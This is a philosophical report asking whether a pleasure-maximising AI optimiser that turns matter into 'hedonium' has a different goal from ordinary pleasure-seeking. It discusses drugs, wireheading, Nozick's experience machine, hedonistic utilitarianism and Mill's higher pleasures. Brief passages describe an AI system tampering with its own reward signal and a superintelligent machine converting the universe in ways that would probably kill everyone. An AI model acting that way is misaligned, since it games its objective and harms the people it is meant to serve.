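# Is a Pleasure-Maximising Optimiser a Different Kind of Goal from Ordinary Pleasure-Seeking?

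## The goals being compared

A pleasure-maximising optimiser is a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to bring about as much pleasure as possible. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually picture it as a machine far more capable than any human, which turns all the matter within its reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. Ordinary people also seek pleasure, which is part of why they eat sweets, drink wine, take drugs and listen to music. Some philosophers think the optimiser only carries this aim further. Others think that isolating pleasure from everything else people want, and maximising it on a vast scale, makes it a different aim, or at least one that we must judge differently.

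In this report, pleasure means the felt goodness of an experience, whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses the word broadly, to include all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. It warns that stock examples such as sweets and caresses can mislead, because they suggest that only short, intense episodes count. A cheerful person's background mood is also pleasure, and over time such moods matter more than short episodes to how a life feels. There are rival theories of what this felt goodness consists in, which a later section explains.

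### From a dessert to hedonium

A diner orders a chocolate tart at the end of a meal. She wants the taste and a little more time with her friends, and after one slice she has had enough. Her pleasure is distinct from the taste, because hunger and past experience change how pleasant a flavour is. A second slice may taste the same and please her much less.

A drink is slightly different because alcohol also acts directly on the brain. The drinker may enjoy the flavour and the company, but the alcohol can lift her mood even if she dislikes the taste. Flavour plays no part with heroin, which acts on the brain's opioid receptors and can produce intense pleasure without any meal, friend or achievement. Regular users often also take it to hold off withdrawal, so relief from pain is part of the motive.

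An electrode can stimulate the brain's reward system without a drug. James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats in the 1950s and found that the animals would work for the current, though this doesn't establish whether they enjoyed it. Larry Niven, an American science fiction writer, imagined a human version in *Death by Ecstasy* (Niven, 1969), which first appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* entry. The story opens with the police finding a dead man grinning in an armchair in a nearly empty flat. A cord runs from a wall socket to a "droud" on top of his head, a small cylinder that feeds current to the brains of addicts. People usually trace the word "wirehead" to this story. Its meaning has since widened to cover any person, animal or machine that stimulates its own reward system directly instead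 of doing what normally triggers it. In writing on AI, it mostly refers to a system that tampers with its own reward signal.

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, while believing they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose their experiences in advance, with help from businesses that have researched the lives of many other people. The machine is far more elaborate than Niven's droud, which supplies only current, because it creates whole scenes. It doesn't have to supply pleasure, since a user could presumably order grief or hard work. Nozick asked whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside, and researchers have since put versions of this question to the public.

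The next case is a being engineered for constant bliss, which needs no machine because its pleasure is built in. David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, contrasts two versions, undifferentiated bliss and a raised hedonic set-point, meaning a higher level of mood around which a person's feelings rise and fall. Someone with a raised set-point would still find some things better than others, and Pearce thinks this change would intuitively preserve most of her values, memories and preferences. If she were turned into undifferentiated bliss, it seems the result would no longer be her.

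The undifferentiated version resembles some older examples in philosophy. Plato objected that someone living a life of pleasure alone would have no memory of pleasure, or even the thought that they were pleased, and that this would be the life of an oyster. Richard Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", which he names after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. It feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but it lives for an extremely long time. According to what Kraut calls McTaggart's thesis, the oyster will eventually have had more well-being than the best human life of normal length. The engineered being's life also contains nothing but pleasure, but its pleasure is more intense.

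The last case is an agent that converts matter into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word on his blog, in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He began with energy. The Sun puts out vastly more of it than life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems at a much lower energy cost than the animals themselves. A designer could then strip the software down to the features that matter for pleasure. Shulman gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware optimised in this way, and "dolorium" to its counterpart for pain. For someone who counts only pleasure and pain, the value of colonising the galaxy would come to roughly:

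net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

H is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule or per computation, and D is the pain dolorium yields on the same measure. There is too little human and animal life to affect the result. Shulman's default assumption was that H equals D. In evolved animals, pleasure and pain steer behaviour, and he noted that a deadly injury may hurt more than an orgasm pleases because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating. Hedonium has no behaviour to steer, so its designer can set the pleasure to the maximum. If Shulman is right, human experience is a poor guide to how intense pleasure could be. One commenter disagreed, arguing that pain is easy to induce while pleasure seems hard to induce.

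The word came into wider use after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines much more intelligent than people. By that September the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, was disputing its proposal to turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium while sparing our own galaxy. (Bostrom thought that a conversion without exceptions would probably kill everyone, a point that belongs to the moral argument about scale.)

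Bostrom (2014) also described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might save computing resources. It could leave out memory, perception, language and executive function, and simulate little more than reward circuitry. It could model minds coarsely, store the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their machinery. These shortcuts would yield more pleasure from the same resources, provided they leave the pleasure intact. The AI would judge whether they do by its own definition of pleasure, so an error in the definition would carry over into everything it builds.

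"Orgasmium" is another name for hedonium, which the LessWrong forum's wiki describes as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry says that some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym, while others use it to mean matter optimised for whatever a utilitarian ultimately values, which might be satisfied preferences. A contributor to an older LessWrong discussion said that orgasmium must be sentient but utilitronium need not be.

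### Hedonism, final goals and maximisers

"Hedonism" refers to two separate claims. Psychological hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* finds both claims in the opening lines of a treatise on morals and law by the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, but a person can accept one and reject the other. For example, someone might think that people want many things for their own sake, but that only the pleasure in their lives has any value. Below, "hedonism" without an adjective means the ethical claim.

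Hedonism alone doesn't settle whose pleasure an agent should promote, or whether the agent must promote as much of it as possible. Hedonistic utilitarianism settles both by requiring us to bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. On Bentham's quantitative view, the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. We then get the total by multiplying each pleasure's intensity by its duration, adding the results across all beings that can feel, and subtracting the same sum for their pains.

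A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) remarks that Bostrom's book relies on the idea without defining it, and describes final goals similarly, as the ones an agent's other goals serve. A test from the debate about hedonism counts a desire as basic if the agent would have it regardless of any thought about what else its object might bring about. The diner's wish to find a parking space near the restaurant fails this test, while her wish to enjoy the tart probably passes.

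Most people seem to have plural goals, meaning several final goals, none of which reduces to another. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Joseph Butler observed that people desire esteem, love and knowledge, none of which is pleasure. Psychological hedonists reply that people desire these things only because they expect pleasure from them. If they are right, human beings already have a single final goal. A later section covers the evidence for and against this view.

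A maximiser always picks the option with the most of what it values, and never counts any amount as enough. Maximising is separate from having only one goal. An agent that gives weights to pleasure, knowledge and friendship and always chooses the option with the highest weighted total is a maximiser with several goals. A man could also care only about pleasure and consider one warm afternoon a week enough. The optimiser that converts matter into hedonium both has a single final goal and maximises.

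### Four ways in which goals can differ

When someone calls the optimiser's aim "a different kind of goal", they could mean any of four things.

People who call the optimiser's goal a different kind of goal may mean that it has a different object, as when two people order the same tart, one for the pleasure of eating it and the other to please the cook. Or they may mean that it has a different structure, which depends on whether pleasure is one aim among several, with a point at which the agent has had enough, or the only aim, without limit.

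Goals can also differ in whose pleasure the agent seeks, its own or anyone's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between egoistic and universalist ethical hedonism. The universalist form includes every entity that can feel pleasure or pain, whether human or non-human, natural or artificial.

The last thing to compare is the agent's power, although power is not strictly part of a goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a very intelligent machine might have the sole fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is true, we cannot infer an agent's goal from its abilities, or its abilities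 from its goal. We still need to consider power separately, because a person who finds the optimiser alarming may be reacting to its power and not to its goal.

The cases then compare roughly as follows.

| Case | Object | Structure | Scope | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | Pleasure, taste, company | One aim among many, soon satisfied | Own pleasure | One person |
| Drink | Pleasure, taste, company | Usually one aim among many | Own pleasure | One person |
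| Heroin | Pleasure, relief from withdrawal | Can crowd out other aims | Own pleasure | One person |
| Electrode | Stimulation of the reward system, and perhaps pleasure | Can crowd out other aims | Own pleasure | A person, animal or machine |
| Experience machine | Chosen experiences, pleasant or not | Depends on the user | Own experience | One person, and those who run the machine |
| Being engineered for bliss | Pleasure | Depends on the designer | The being's pleasure | Whoever designs the being |
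| Hedonium | Pleasure | The only aim, without limit | Anyone's pleasure, including that of minds made for the purpose | A machine of great power |

In the row for the engineered being, the goal belongs to the designer, and the being itself may want nothing. Similarly, the machine that produces hedonium need not feel any pleasure.

If the diner orders the tart for the pleasure of eating it, her goal and the hedonium-builder's share an object, at least in part. The goals differ in structure, because she also cares about her friends, her health and the bill, and stops after one slice. They differ in scope, because the pleasure she seeks is her own. The builder may also have far greater resources, such as a whole galaxy.

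Each of these differences can vary independently of the others. If the diner loses interest in everything except her own pleasure and can never have enough of it, her goal matches the builder's in object and structure but differs in scope. She could also make the same thing as the builder, since Shulman mentioned agents who might turn themselves into hedonium out of concern for their own pleasure. A volunteer who hands out ice cream to strangers has something of the builder's scope, but also has a job, a family and an ordinary person's means. A machine as powerful as the builder might have no final goal except to keep its owner supplied with tarts, whether or not he enjoys them. It would resemble the builder in power and single-mindedness, but its goal would have a different object. The following sections specify which of these four respects is at issue when they call two goals the same or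 different.

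## The argument that engineered pleasure is no different from drugs or simple sensory reward

The no-difference argument holds that engineered pleasure differs in no essential way from drugs or simple sensory reward. If it works, the diner with her chocolate tart and the machine that builds hedonium are after the same thing. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasure is good because of how it feels.
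2. How it feels does not depend on its source.
3. The steps from dessert to drug to electrode to hedonium change the source of the pleasure, and perhaps the amount, but nothing else about it.
4. So someone who seeks pleasure for the way it feels seeks the same thing at every step.

Line 2 is false if taken literally, because eating a tart feels different from taking heroin. It must mean that the same feeling could have come from another source and been just as good. If a current through an electrode gave the diner exactly the pleasure she gets from the tart, that pleasure would be worth as much in itself, although she might miss her friends' company.

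The conclusion also applies only to people who want pleasure for how it feels. Someone who orders the tart to please the cook would get nothing she wanted from an electrode.

### Why the source might not matter

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality in human experience, such as colours, sounds and smells. The scientist can describe the last two qualities only as good and bad. Rawlette concludes that goodness and badness are part of what these experiences feel like. She calls her view analytic hedonism because she thinks it is true by definition. On this view, being good in itself just means having this felt quality. If we had never felt pleasure or pain, we might still want things, but we would not know what it meant for something to be worth wanting for its own sake.

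It follows that the source of a pleasure cannot make it better or worse in itself. Rawlette accepts that even a torturer's pleasure is as valuable in itself as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird, if the two feel equally good. She still thinks it is terrible for anyone to enjoy torture, because of what people who enjoy it do to others.

G. E. Moore, a British philosopher, objected to definitions of this sort in 1903 on the grounds that we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, which would be odd if "good" simply meant "pleasant". Rawlette replies that the question makes sense only because "good" can also mean good in its effects, or good overall, and that nobody could sensibly call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. That seems right, but it shows only that pleasure is good, not that it is the only good thing. Someone who says that a discovery was good in itself although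 nobody enjoyed it may be wrong, but we understand the claim.

The no-difference argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim that only pleasure is good. Someone can accept the whole argument and also think that friendship and knowledge are good.

The argument requires the tart, the heroin and the hedonium to share some felt quality. Rawlette points to research by Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated physical and mental pleasures on a single scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest total. She also notes that opiates, which can take away the badness of pain, reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. This evidence is only suggestive. People can also compare a holiday with a new car, and the two need not share any quality that explains the comparison. Philosophers disagree about whether all pleasures share a feeling, as the next section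 explains.

The futurist Greg Stock made a more practical claim in a talk that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) recalls in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulation of it. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take the pills, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

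Stock and Yudkowsky agreed that a pill could supply the pleasure. They disagreed about whether pleasure was all that Yudkowsky wanted from science. He wanted both a real discovery and someone's joy in it. So if Stock's prediction came true, it would show that pills give more pleasure than science does, but that would give people a reason to take them mainly if they do science for the pleasure.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the pill could work. The joy might last a while, but the taker's "mental tongue" would probe for the accomplishment and find nothing. The commenter compared this to phantom limbs, where, on one theory, the brain detects an inconsistency, becomes confused and produces pain. Similarly, a participant in a later LessWrong discussion could imagine intense pleasure, but couldn't imagine an intense feeling of achievement without flying a spaceship, or at least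 seeming to fly one.

A better pill could also supply the false belief that one has made a discovery, as Nozick's experience machine would, but hedonium may have no beliefs. If pride in a discovery requires that belief, such hedonium cannot contain the pride, though it might contain something closer to the warmth of heroin. The scientist and the hedonium-builder would then both want pleasure, but of very different kinds.

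### Orgasmium and antibiotics

LessWrong users argued about the same question in January 2013, after a commenter asked whether the forum had turned against orgasmium. The commenter reasoned that being orgasmium is by definition more pleasant than not being it, so a hedonistic utilitarian makes a mistake by refusing to become it. The argument was qualified by the point that a human can make other people happier and orgasmium presumably cannot.

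Setting outside effects aside, the commenter then compared Yudkowsky's preference for real discoveries to the choice of someone dying of a horrible disease who refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural. The commenter believed that choices can't be wrong, but thought hers was misguided. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had likewise turned a mere means to happiness into a final goal.

The analogy counts against rejecting engineered pleasure merely because it is artificial, since antibiotics and chocolate tarts are artificial too. But Yudkowsky objected to the pill because it leaves out the discovery, and he would presumably accept a discovery made with artificial instruments.

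Several people replied that the patient is confused about the facts. Her body is almost certainly not natural in the sense she has in mind, "natural" may not mean anything definite, and she would probably lose interest in being natural if she knew more chemistry. Someone who would rather make a discovery than hallucinate one need not be confused about anything, since he knows exactly what the pill does. This reply seems to succeed, because it distinguishes the two cases without relying on any disputed theory of value.

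One participant went further and argued that a final goal can't be mistaken. A person might be wrong about whether she wants something, or about what it is like. But if she knows the facts and her own mind, and still doesn't want to become orgasmium, she isn't making a mistake. The original commenter largely agreed, and made only the narrower claim that her refusal produces less pleasure and so fails by the standard of hedonistic utilitarianism. The participant asked why that should matter to someone who doesn't accept the standard.

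If nobody can be mistaken in a final goal, then a person who wants only to become orgasmium makes no mistake either, and neither does a machine that wants only to build hedonium. Rawlette would reject the reply, since she thinks it is a fact that pleasure is good, whatever attitude anyone takes to it. In any case, the reply concerns whether a goal can be criticised, so it applies equally whether the diner and the builder have the same goal or different ones.

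Another participant objected on hedonistic grounds. Turning people into orgasmium would take a great deal of science, and nobody could be sure that they had found the best method. Once everyone had become orgasmium, nobody would be left to improve the method or to discover a better argument against hedonistic utilitarianism. This is a good reason for hedonists not to convert everyone too soon. The objection is weaker against a machine that builds hedonium without becoming hedonium itself, because the machine could continue the research.

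Someone else said that becoming orgasmium would end their existence, and that they didn't care about the pleasure of whatever came afterwards. Pearce had a similar worry about undifferentiated bliss. Whether the self survives matters a great deal to a person who seeks her own pleasure, but not to an agent that wants pleasure to exist, whoever feels it.

### The argument in reverse

The no-difference argument can be run in either direction. Someone who sees nothing wrong with enjoying dessert is under pressure to accept hedonium, because no step from dessert to hedonium changes anything essential. But someone who thinks a life on heroin is wasted can use the same premise to conclude that a galaxy of hedonium would be wasted too. Since both people accept the premise, we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

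Lincoln Cannon (2013) warns in *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?* that wireheading may already have begun in subtle ways, through drugs, alcohol, pornography and gambling, or even candy and video games. He expects a full wirehead to neglect friends and family, exhaust whatever resources support the habit, and face terrible withdrawal if it stops. He also argues that people who try wireheading before deciding whether they want it will probably no longer be able to choose otherwise.

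Cannon also claims that everyone wants persistent pleasure by definition, because pleasure is the experience of satisfying wants. That definition would let the no-difference argument succeed too easily. The diner will feel pleased when she gets home safely, but what she wants is the safe journey. Cannon himself allows that one part of a person may want to be a wirehead while another part doesn't.

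He is more persuasive when he argues that wireheading is hard to judge from outside. Wireheads see nothing wrong with their condition, or not enough to make them stop, and people who have never tried it don't know what they are missing. A LessWrong user in the orgasmium discussion described a roommate who ate hallucinogenic mushrooms and then spent about two hours knocking over a jug of orange juice and picking it up again. It looked silly to the user, but the roommate called it the best thing ever and seemed to mean it. The user couldn't feel the pleasure, and the roommate was in no condition to compare it with other experiences.

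Another participant thought that our horror at hedonium has the same cause. They said that a universe full of brains that each store an infinite number sounds disturbing, and one full of people riding rocket-powered dinosaurs sounds great, but they are the same universe and we just can't see inside the brains. This is fair if the brains simulate the rides, but it doesn't apply to hedonium that has no memory, perception or thought, because it would contain no rides.

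The judgements at the two ends of the chain also differ in scope. People who call dessert good usually mean one pleasure in an evening that contains much else, while people who call a life on heroin wasted are judging the whole life. Someone can consistently hold both views by believing that heroin feels good and that a good life needs more than feeling good. The no-difference argument includes no objection to the second belief.

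### Pleasure without the harms of drugs

A life on heroin usually contains a lot of misery, so people who call it wasted may not be objecting to the pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes philosophers' hedonism from "folk hedonism", the everyday idea of someone who never misses a chance for sex, drugs and rock 'n' roll, even when this leads to health problems and regret. A hedonist in the philosophers' sense counts next month's withdrawal as well as tonight's pleasure, so she can condemn most heroin habits without objecting to the pleasure itself.

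*Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay from the blog Qualia Computing, treats the harms as engineering problems. With drugs such as amphetamines and opioids, each use gives less pleasure than the one before, and the opposite feeling follows, so calming drugs lead to anxiety and stimulants to depression. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres apparently avoid both problems, according to the essay, but mice and some people with these electrodes stimulate themselves so often that they neglect food and sleep. People feel compelled to do this mainly when they are suffering, and can refrain if they already feel good.

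The essay describes another problem with relying on a single kind of pleasure. Stimulants, exercise and anticipation bring "fast euphoria", while opioids, massages and hugs bring "slow euphoria". A third kind, "spiritual euphoria", comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so someone on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. It also narrows attention to the present, so a person who would normally save for retirement may care only about the next three to nine hours.

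The proposed solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes another kind easier to feel. For example, two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, wake up full of energy and work hard at making other people happy. In the afternoon they explore strange and creative states of mind, and at night they relax as deeply as if on heroin, but without the damage. They feel wonderful all day and never crave more of the same, because each state soon gives way to the next.

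Nobody knows how to do this. According to the essay, the research will probably cost billions of dollars and occupy hundreds of thousands of researchers over the coming centuries. But the no-difference argument depends only on its being possible. If Link and Leona are possible, then tolerance, withdrawal and neglect are side effects of current methods and not part of pleasure itself.

Link and Leona are less useful as a defence of hedonium. Their design removes the harms of drugs partly by restoring what drugs crowd out, including work, company, curiosity and an accurate picture of their surroundings. The essay includes these for practical reasons, warning that "pure replicators", minds that care only about surviving and reproducing, would outcompete people lost in a single kind of bliss. Hedonium protected by a powerful machine would face no such competition, so its designer could leave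 out everything but the pleasure. Someone who would happily live like Link and Leona might still refuse to become hedonium.

Other writers find different faults in reward stimulation. Alexey Turchin and a co-author list overdose, lack of self-care and lower fertility among its dangers. They think it is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly but fear it could contribute to the collapse of civilisation. BLTC Research (1999), which favours genetically raising people's hedonic set-point, argues that when a rat stimulates its own brain, the electrical pleasure has value. But it adds that the rat cannot plan, reflect or choose to stop, and so cannot connect this pleasure with the rest of its life.

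These objections affect the cases differently.

| Objection | Life on heroin | Link and Leona | Hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance and withdrawal | Usually applies | Removed, if the design works | Need not apply |
| Neglect of health, work and family | Often applies | Removed, if the design works | It has no duties, though its builder may harm others |
| Inability to stop | Often applies | Removed, if the design works | Applies, but it may have no other aims to frustrate |
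| Little in life besides pleasure | Often applies | Does not apply | Applies completely |

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), an early study of engineered states in AI models, describes trained inputs called "euphorics" that raise a model's measured wellbeing without hurting its abilities, although Futurism reports signs of addiction in extreme cases. Very few experts think today's models feel anything, so these findings show little about pleasure.

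To isolate the pleasure, suppose the diner has a pill with no health risks, no withdrawal and no effect on her duties. She takes it on a free evening and enjoys herself more than she ever has over dinner. Most of the usual arguments against drugs don't apply here. Many people would still object if she took it every evening for the rest of her life, but their objection would have to be to what she was missing.

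Some would say the pill deceives her. In an older LessWrong discussion, a commenter accepted that the semblance of pleasure is pleasure, but denied that the semblance of power is power. People enjoy feeling knowledgeable, strong or charming partly because these qualities help them get other things they want. A pill that made the diner feel knowledgeable would give her real pleasure but leave her as ignorant as before. This objection concerns the belief that comes with the pleasure, so it does not apply to a pill that produces only a pleasant glow, or to hedonium that has no beliefs.

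### Whether small steps preserve the goal

Small steps can add up to a difference in kind, even if no single step makes that difference. If a diner takes one crumb from her tart, she still has a tart, but if she keeps taking crumbs, she ends up with an empty plate.

The no-difference argument escapes this problem only if each step leaves the object of desire unchanged. If the diner wants exactly what the drinker wants, and the drinker wants exactly what the heroin user wants, then the diner and the heroin user want the same thing. But if each pair wants only roughly the same thing, the first and last in the series could want very different things. So we have to check what each step changes, even if it looks small.

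Some of the steps change a lot, as the earlier comparison of the cases showed. At the step to heroin, the diner may still want pleasure, but the rest of her goal for the evening is gone. The electrode might not even give her pleasure, as a later section discusses.

The last step removes memory, perception and thought, and pleasure may not be possible without them. But a machine that filled the galaxy with matter that feels nothing might still have had the same goal as the diner, pleasure, and failed to produce it.

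### What the argument would prove

If the premises of the no-difference argument are true, the diner and the builder want the same thing when they want pleasure. Anyone who denies this but accepts that the diner eats the tart partly for pleasure has to explain how what the builder wants is different, and the fact that the builder's pleasure comes from a machine is not a good explanation.

But the premises don't imply that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting, or that an agent should always want more of it. Link and Leona accept unusually large amounts of pleasure, but their day still depends on getting enough of one kind before moving to another.

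The premises also don't specify whose pleasure to seek. Rawlette thinks we should promote everyone's, and gives three separate arguments. She argues that pain seems to warrant help from anyone who can give it, that nothing in the feeling of pain picks out a particular person who must act, and that nothing about personal identity gives someone a special reason to care about her own future pleasure. If these arguments fail, a person could still get equally good pleasure from a tart and an electrode, but she might have no reason to build hedonium for others.

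The premises also don't depend on how much power the agent has, so they apply equally to a machine that controls a galaxy and a diner who can afford one dessert.

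## The argument that pleasure alone differs from pleasure in a life

Suppose a machine could take the best half-minute of the diner's evening and run it repeatedly in a mind with no past or future. The mind would feel exactly as good as she does. Many people think she could fairly say that this isn't what she came out for, because she wanted pleasure in the life of someone with friends, memories and plans. If so, she and the hedonium-builder have different goals, and the no-difference argument doesn't apply to her, because it covers only people who want pleasure just for the way it feels.

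People who hold this view disagree about what a life adds. It might add other things worth having, such as friendship, or pleasure might be worth something only when it is part of a life. A life might also make better pleasures possible, or it might be necessary for feeling pleasure at all.

### A discovery and someone's joy in it

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky generalises from his refusal of Greg Stock's pills. He thinks that something like science has its full value only if there is both a real achievement and a person who takes joy in it. He wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody would ever see. But he would also be disturbed if people withdrew into holodecks, the simulated worlds of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with characters that have no minds, even if those people never found out. He wouldn't enter a holodeck himself, even if a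 pill could make him forget that he had.

He also cares how people become happy. He prefers a future that people reached by their own efforts to one that feels the same but that a hidden puppet master arranged. He therefore has several final goals, including art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship.

A hedonist could reply that all of these things make people happy, and that happiness must be what they are really after. Yudkowsky answers that when he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants the pain to stop, but he may also want to finish the post. All value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the only consequence that ever matters, and he thinks this is a tough standard to meet.

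The phrase "full value" leaves open how much joy is worth without the discovery. If joy alone is worth even a little, a large enough quantity of hedonium might be worth more than all of science, unless there is a limit to how much value such joy can add up to. Yudkowsky could avoid this by saying that the value lies in the combination of joy and discovery. G. E. Moore held a view of this kind, that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts.

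*The Elements of Well-Being* describes a related theory of what makes a life go well. This objective list theory counts pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy, so a life full of pleasure can still be a poor one. A list theorist can count each item separately and say that a discovery benefits the scientist even if she never enjoys it, whereas Yudkowsky wants the discovery and the joy together.

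Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues against any view on which well-being requires both a good and the pleasure taken in it. Suppose a singer enjoys being famous, then loses her fame while travelling and hears nothing about it. If her well-being depends on having both the fame and the pleasure, she is now worse off, although nothing in her experience has changed. Bramble thinks this is impossible. If events that someone never feels could harm or benefit her, they could do so after her death, and he denies that events after death can do either. Van Gogh's enormous success came after he died, and it doesn't make his life any less unfortunate.

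Some philosophers believe that people can benefit after death, and Bramble admits that his examples don't rule out small benefits. His argument also concerns only what is good for a person. Yudkowsky is describing the future he wants to bring about, and people often want things that won't benefit them. A mother can want her children to flourish after she dies, whether or not it does her any good. So even if Bramble is right about well-being, a scientist can still have the truth of her theory as a final goal.

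### From happy lives to looped moments

The EA Forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* considers what would make a future good, rather than what individuals want. Hedonistic utilitarians aim at pleasure, but people who write about the far future usually describe happy lives. The essay gives the example of Bostrom, who once wrote of maximising the number of worthwhile lives and seemed to equate this with maximising well-being.

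At present, the two aims rarely conflict, because the beings that can feel pleasure have lives. They persist through time, and many form memories, make plans and revise their beliefs. Anyone who wants to add pleasure to the world has to improve the life of such a being or create another one.

Better technology could change this. A programmer might simulate the mental state of a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend, add the experience of hearing her say yes, and run it on a loop. This would produce a lot of pleasure, and would probably take much less computing power than simulating the relationship that led up to it. The man would never marry her, and she would not exist. Future minds might also make no plans and never change their beliefs. They might even have no company, since minds that must keep track of one another may take more computing power than solitary ones.

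The essay's most extreme case is a universe that repeats a single experience, that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. If this were the way to fit in the most pleasure, the author would not want the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible.

A hedonist might answer that this will never happen, because pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require plans, beliefs and a sense of oneself as lasting through time. The only way to maximise pleasure would then be to create beings rather like us. The essay doubts this, but argues that it wouldn't help the hedonist even if it were true, and compares pleasure with GDP. Suppose an economist says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, and a critic describes a country where GDP rises while everybody becomes more miserable. The economist may reply that no such country exists. But if she admits that its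 GDP would not be worth raising, then GDP isn't what fundamentally matters to her. Similarly, hedonists who would reject the butterflies if they were the best source of pleasure do not believe that only pleasure matters, even if the butterflies turn out to be impossible.

This seems right about hedonists who would reject the butterflies, but it gives hedonists who would accept them no reason to change their minds. The comparison with GDP may also suggest more than the argument proves. Few people think GDP is good in itself, whereas a butterfly's pleasure may well be, even if a universe full of it would be a terrible waste. The argument shows only that someone who rejects the butterflies must value something besides pleasure.

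The same test applies to the diner. If she would refuse the looped half-minute even though she believes it would feel just as good, she probably wants more from her evening than the feeling. Her refusal isn't proof, because she might distrust the machine or fear that she wouldn't survive. People's answers about Nozick's experience machine are hard to interpret for the same reason, as a later section explains.

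### Haydn and the oyster

Roger Crisp, a philosopher at Oxford, described a similar choice in 1997, in a passage that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, win success and honour, travel, and be cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of a person floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, the angel offers to let the oyster live for as long as the soul likes.

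By Bentham's measure of intensity times duration, and leaving pain aside, the oyster's life becomes the better one when its length in years exceeds:

77 × (Haydn's average intensity of pleasure ÷ the oyster's)

If Haydn's pleasures are on average a thousand times as intense, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes his after 77,000 years. *Theories of Well-being* reports that many people would still choose the human life over an oyster's life of any length. It adds that this argument isn't decisive, since some people accept that the oyster's life becomes preferable at some point. People who refuse may also be imagining the boredom they would feel after 77,000 years in a bath, which the oyster never feels.

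John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous successor, had an answer long before Crisp wrote the story. When critics called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine, Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that those of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are higher than those of mere sensation. His test was to ask people who know both of the pleasures being compared. If they wouldn't give up the first for any amount of the second, even though the first brings more discontent, then the first is higher in quality. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, give the example of Weber's opera *Oberon*, which delighted Mill while he was recovering from depression. On their reading, the pleasure of *Oberon* is higher than that of lemonade on a hot day, even if the pleasure of the lemonade is more intense.

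The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual objection, that quality reduces to something else. If *Oberon* is better because it is more pleasant, then quality is just a kind of quantity. If it is better because it engages the intellect, then using the intellect is good in itself, and hedonism is false.

In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders defends Mill by comparing pleasure with wine. A drinker can care about both the quality and quantity of wine and trade one against the other, although neither reduces to the other. *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, by Beaumont, describes a common reading of Mill on which the value of a pleasure depends on its quality, intensity and duration together. If we multiply the three, however, a long enough oyster life still has more value than Haydn's. Making Haydn's pleasures a hundred times better in quality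 would only raise the oyster's required lifespan to 7.7 million years. To favour Haydn however long the oyster lives, Mill needs some limit on how much value more of a low pleasure can add, and his remark that the judges would refuse "any quantity" suggests that he believed in one.

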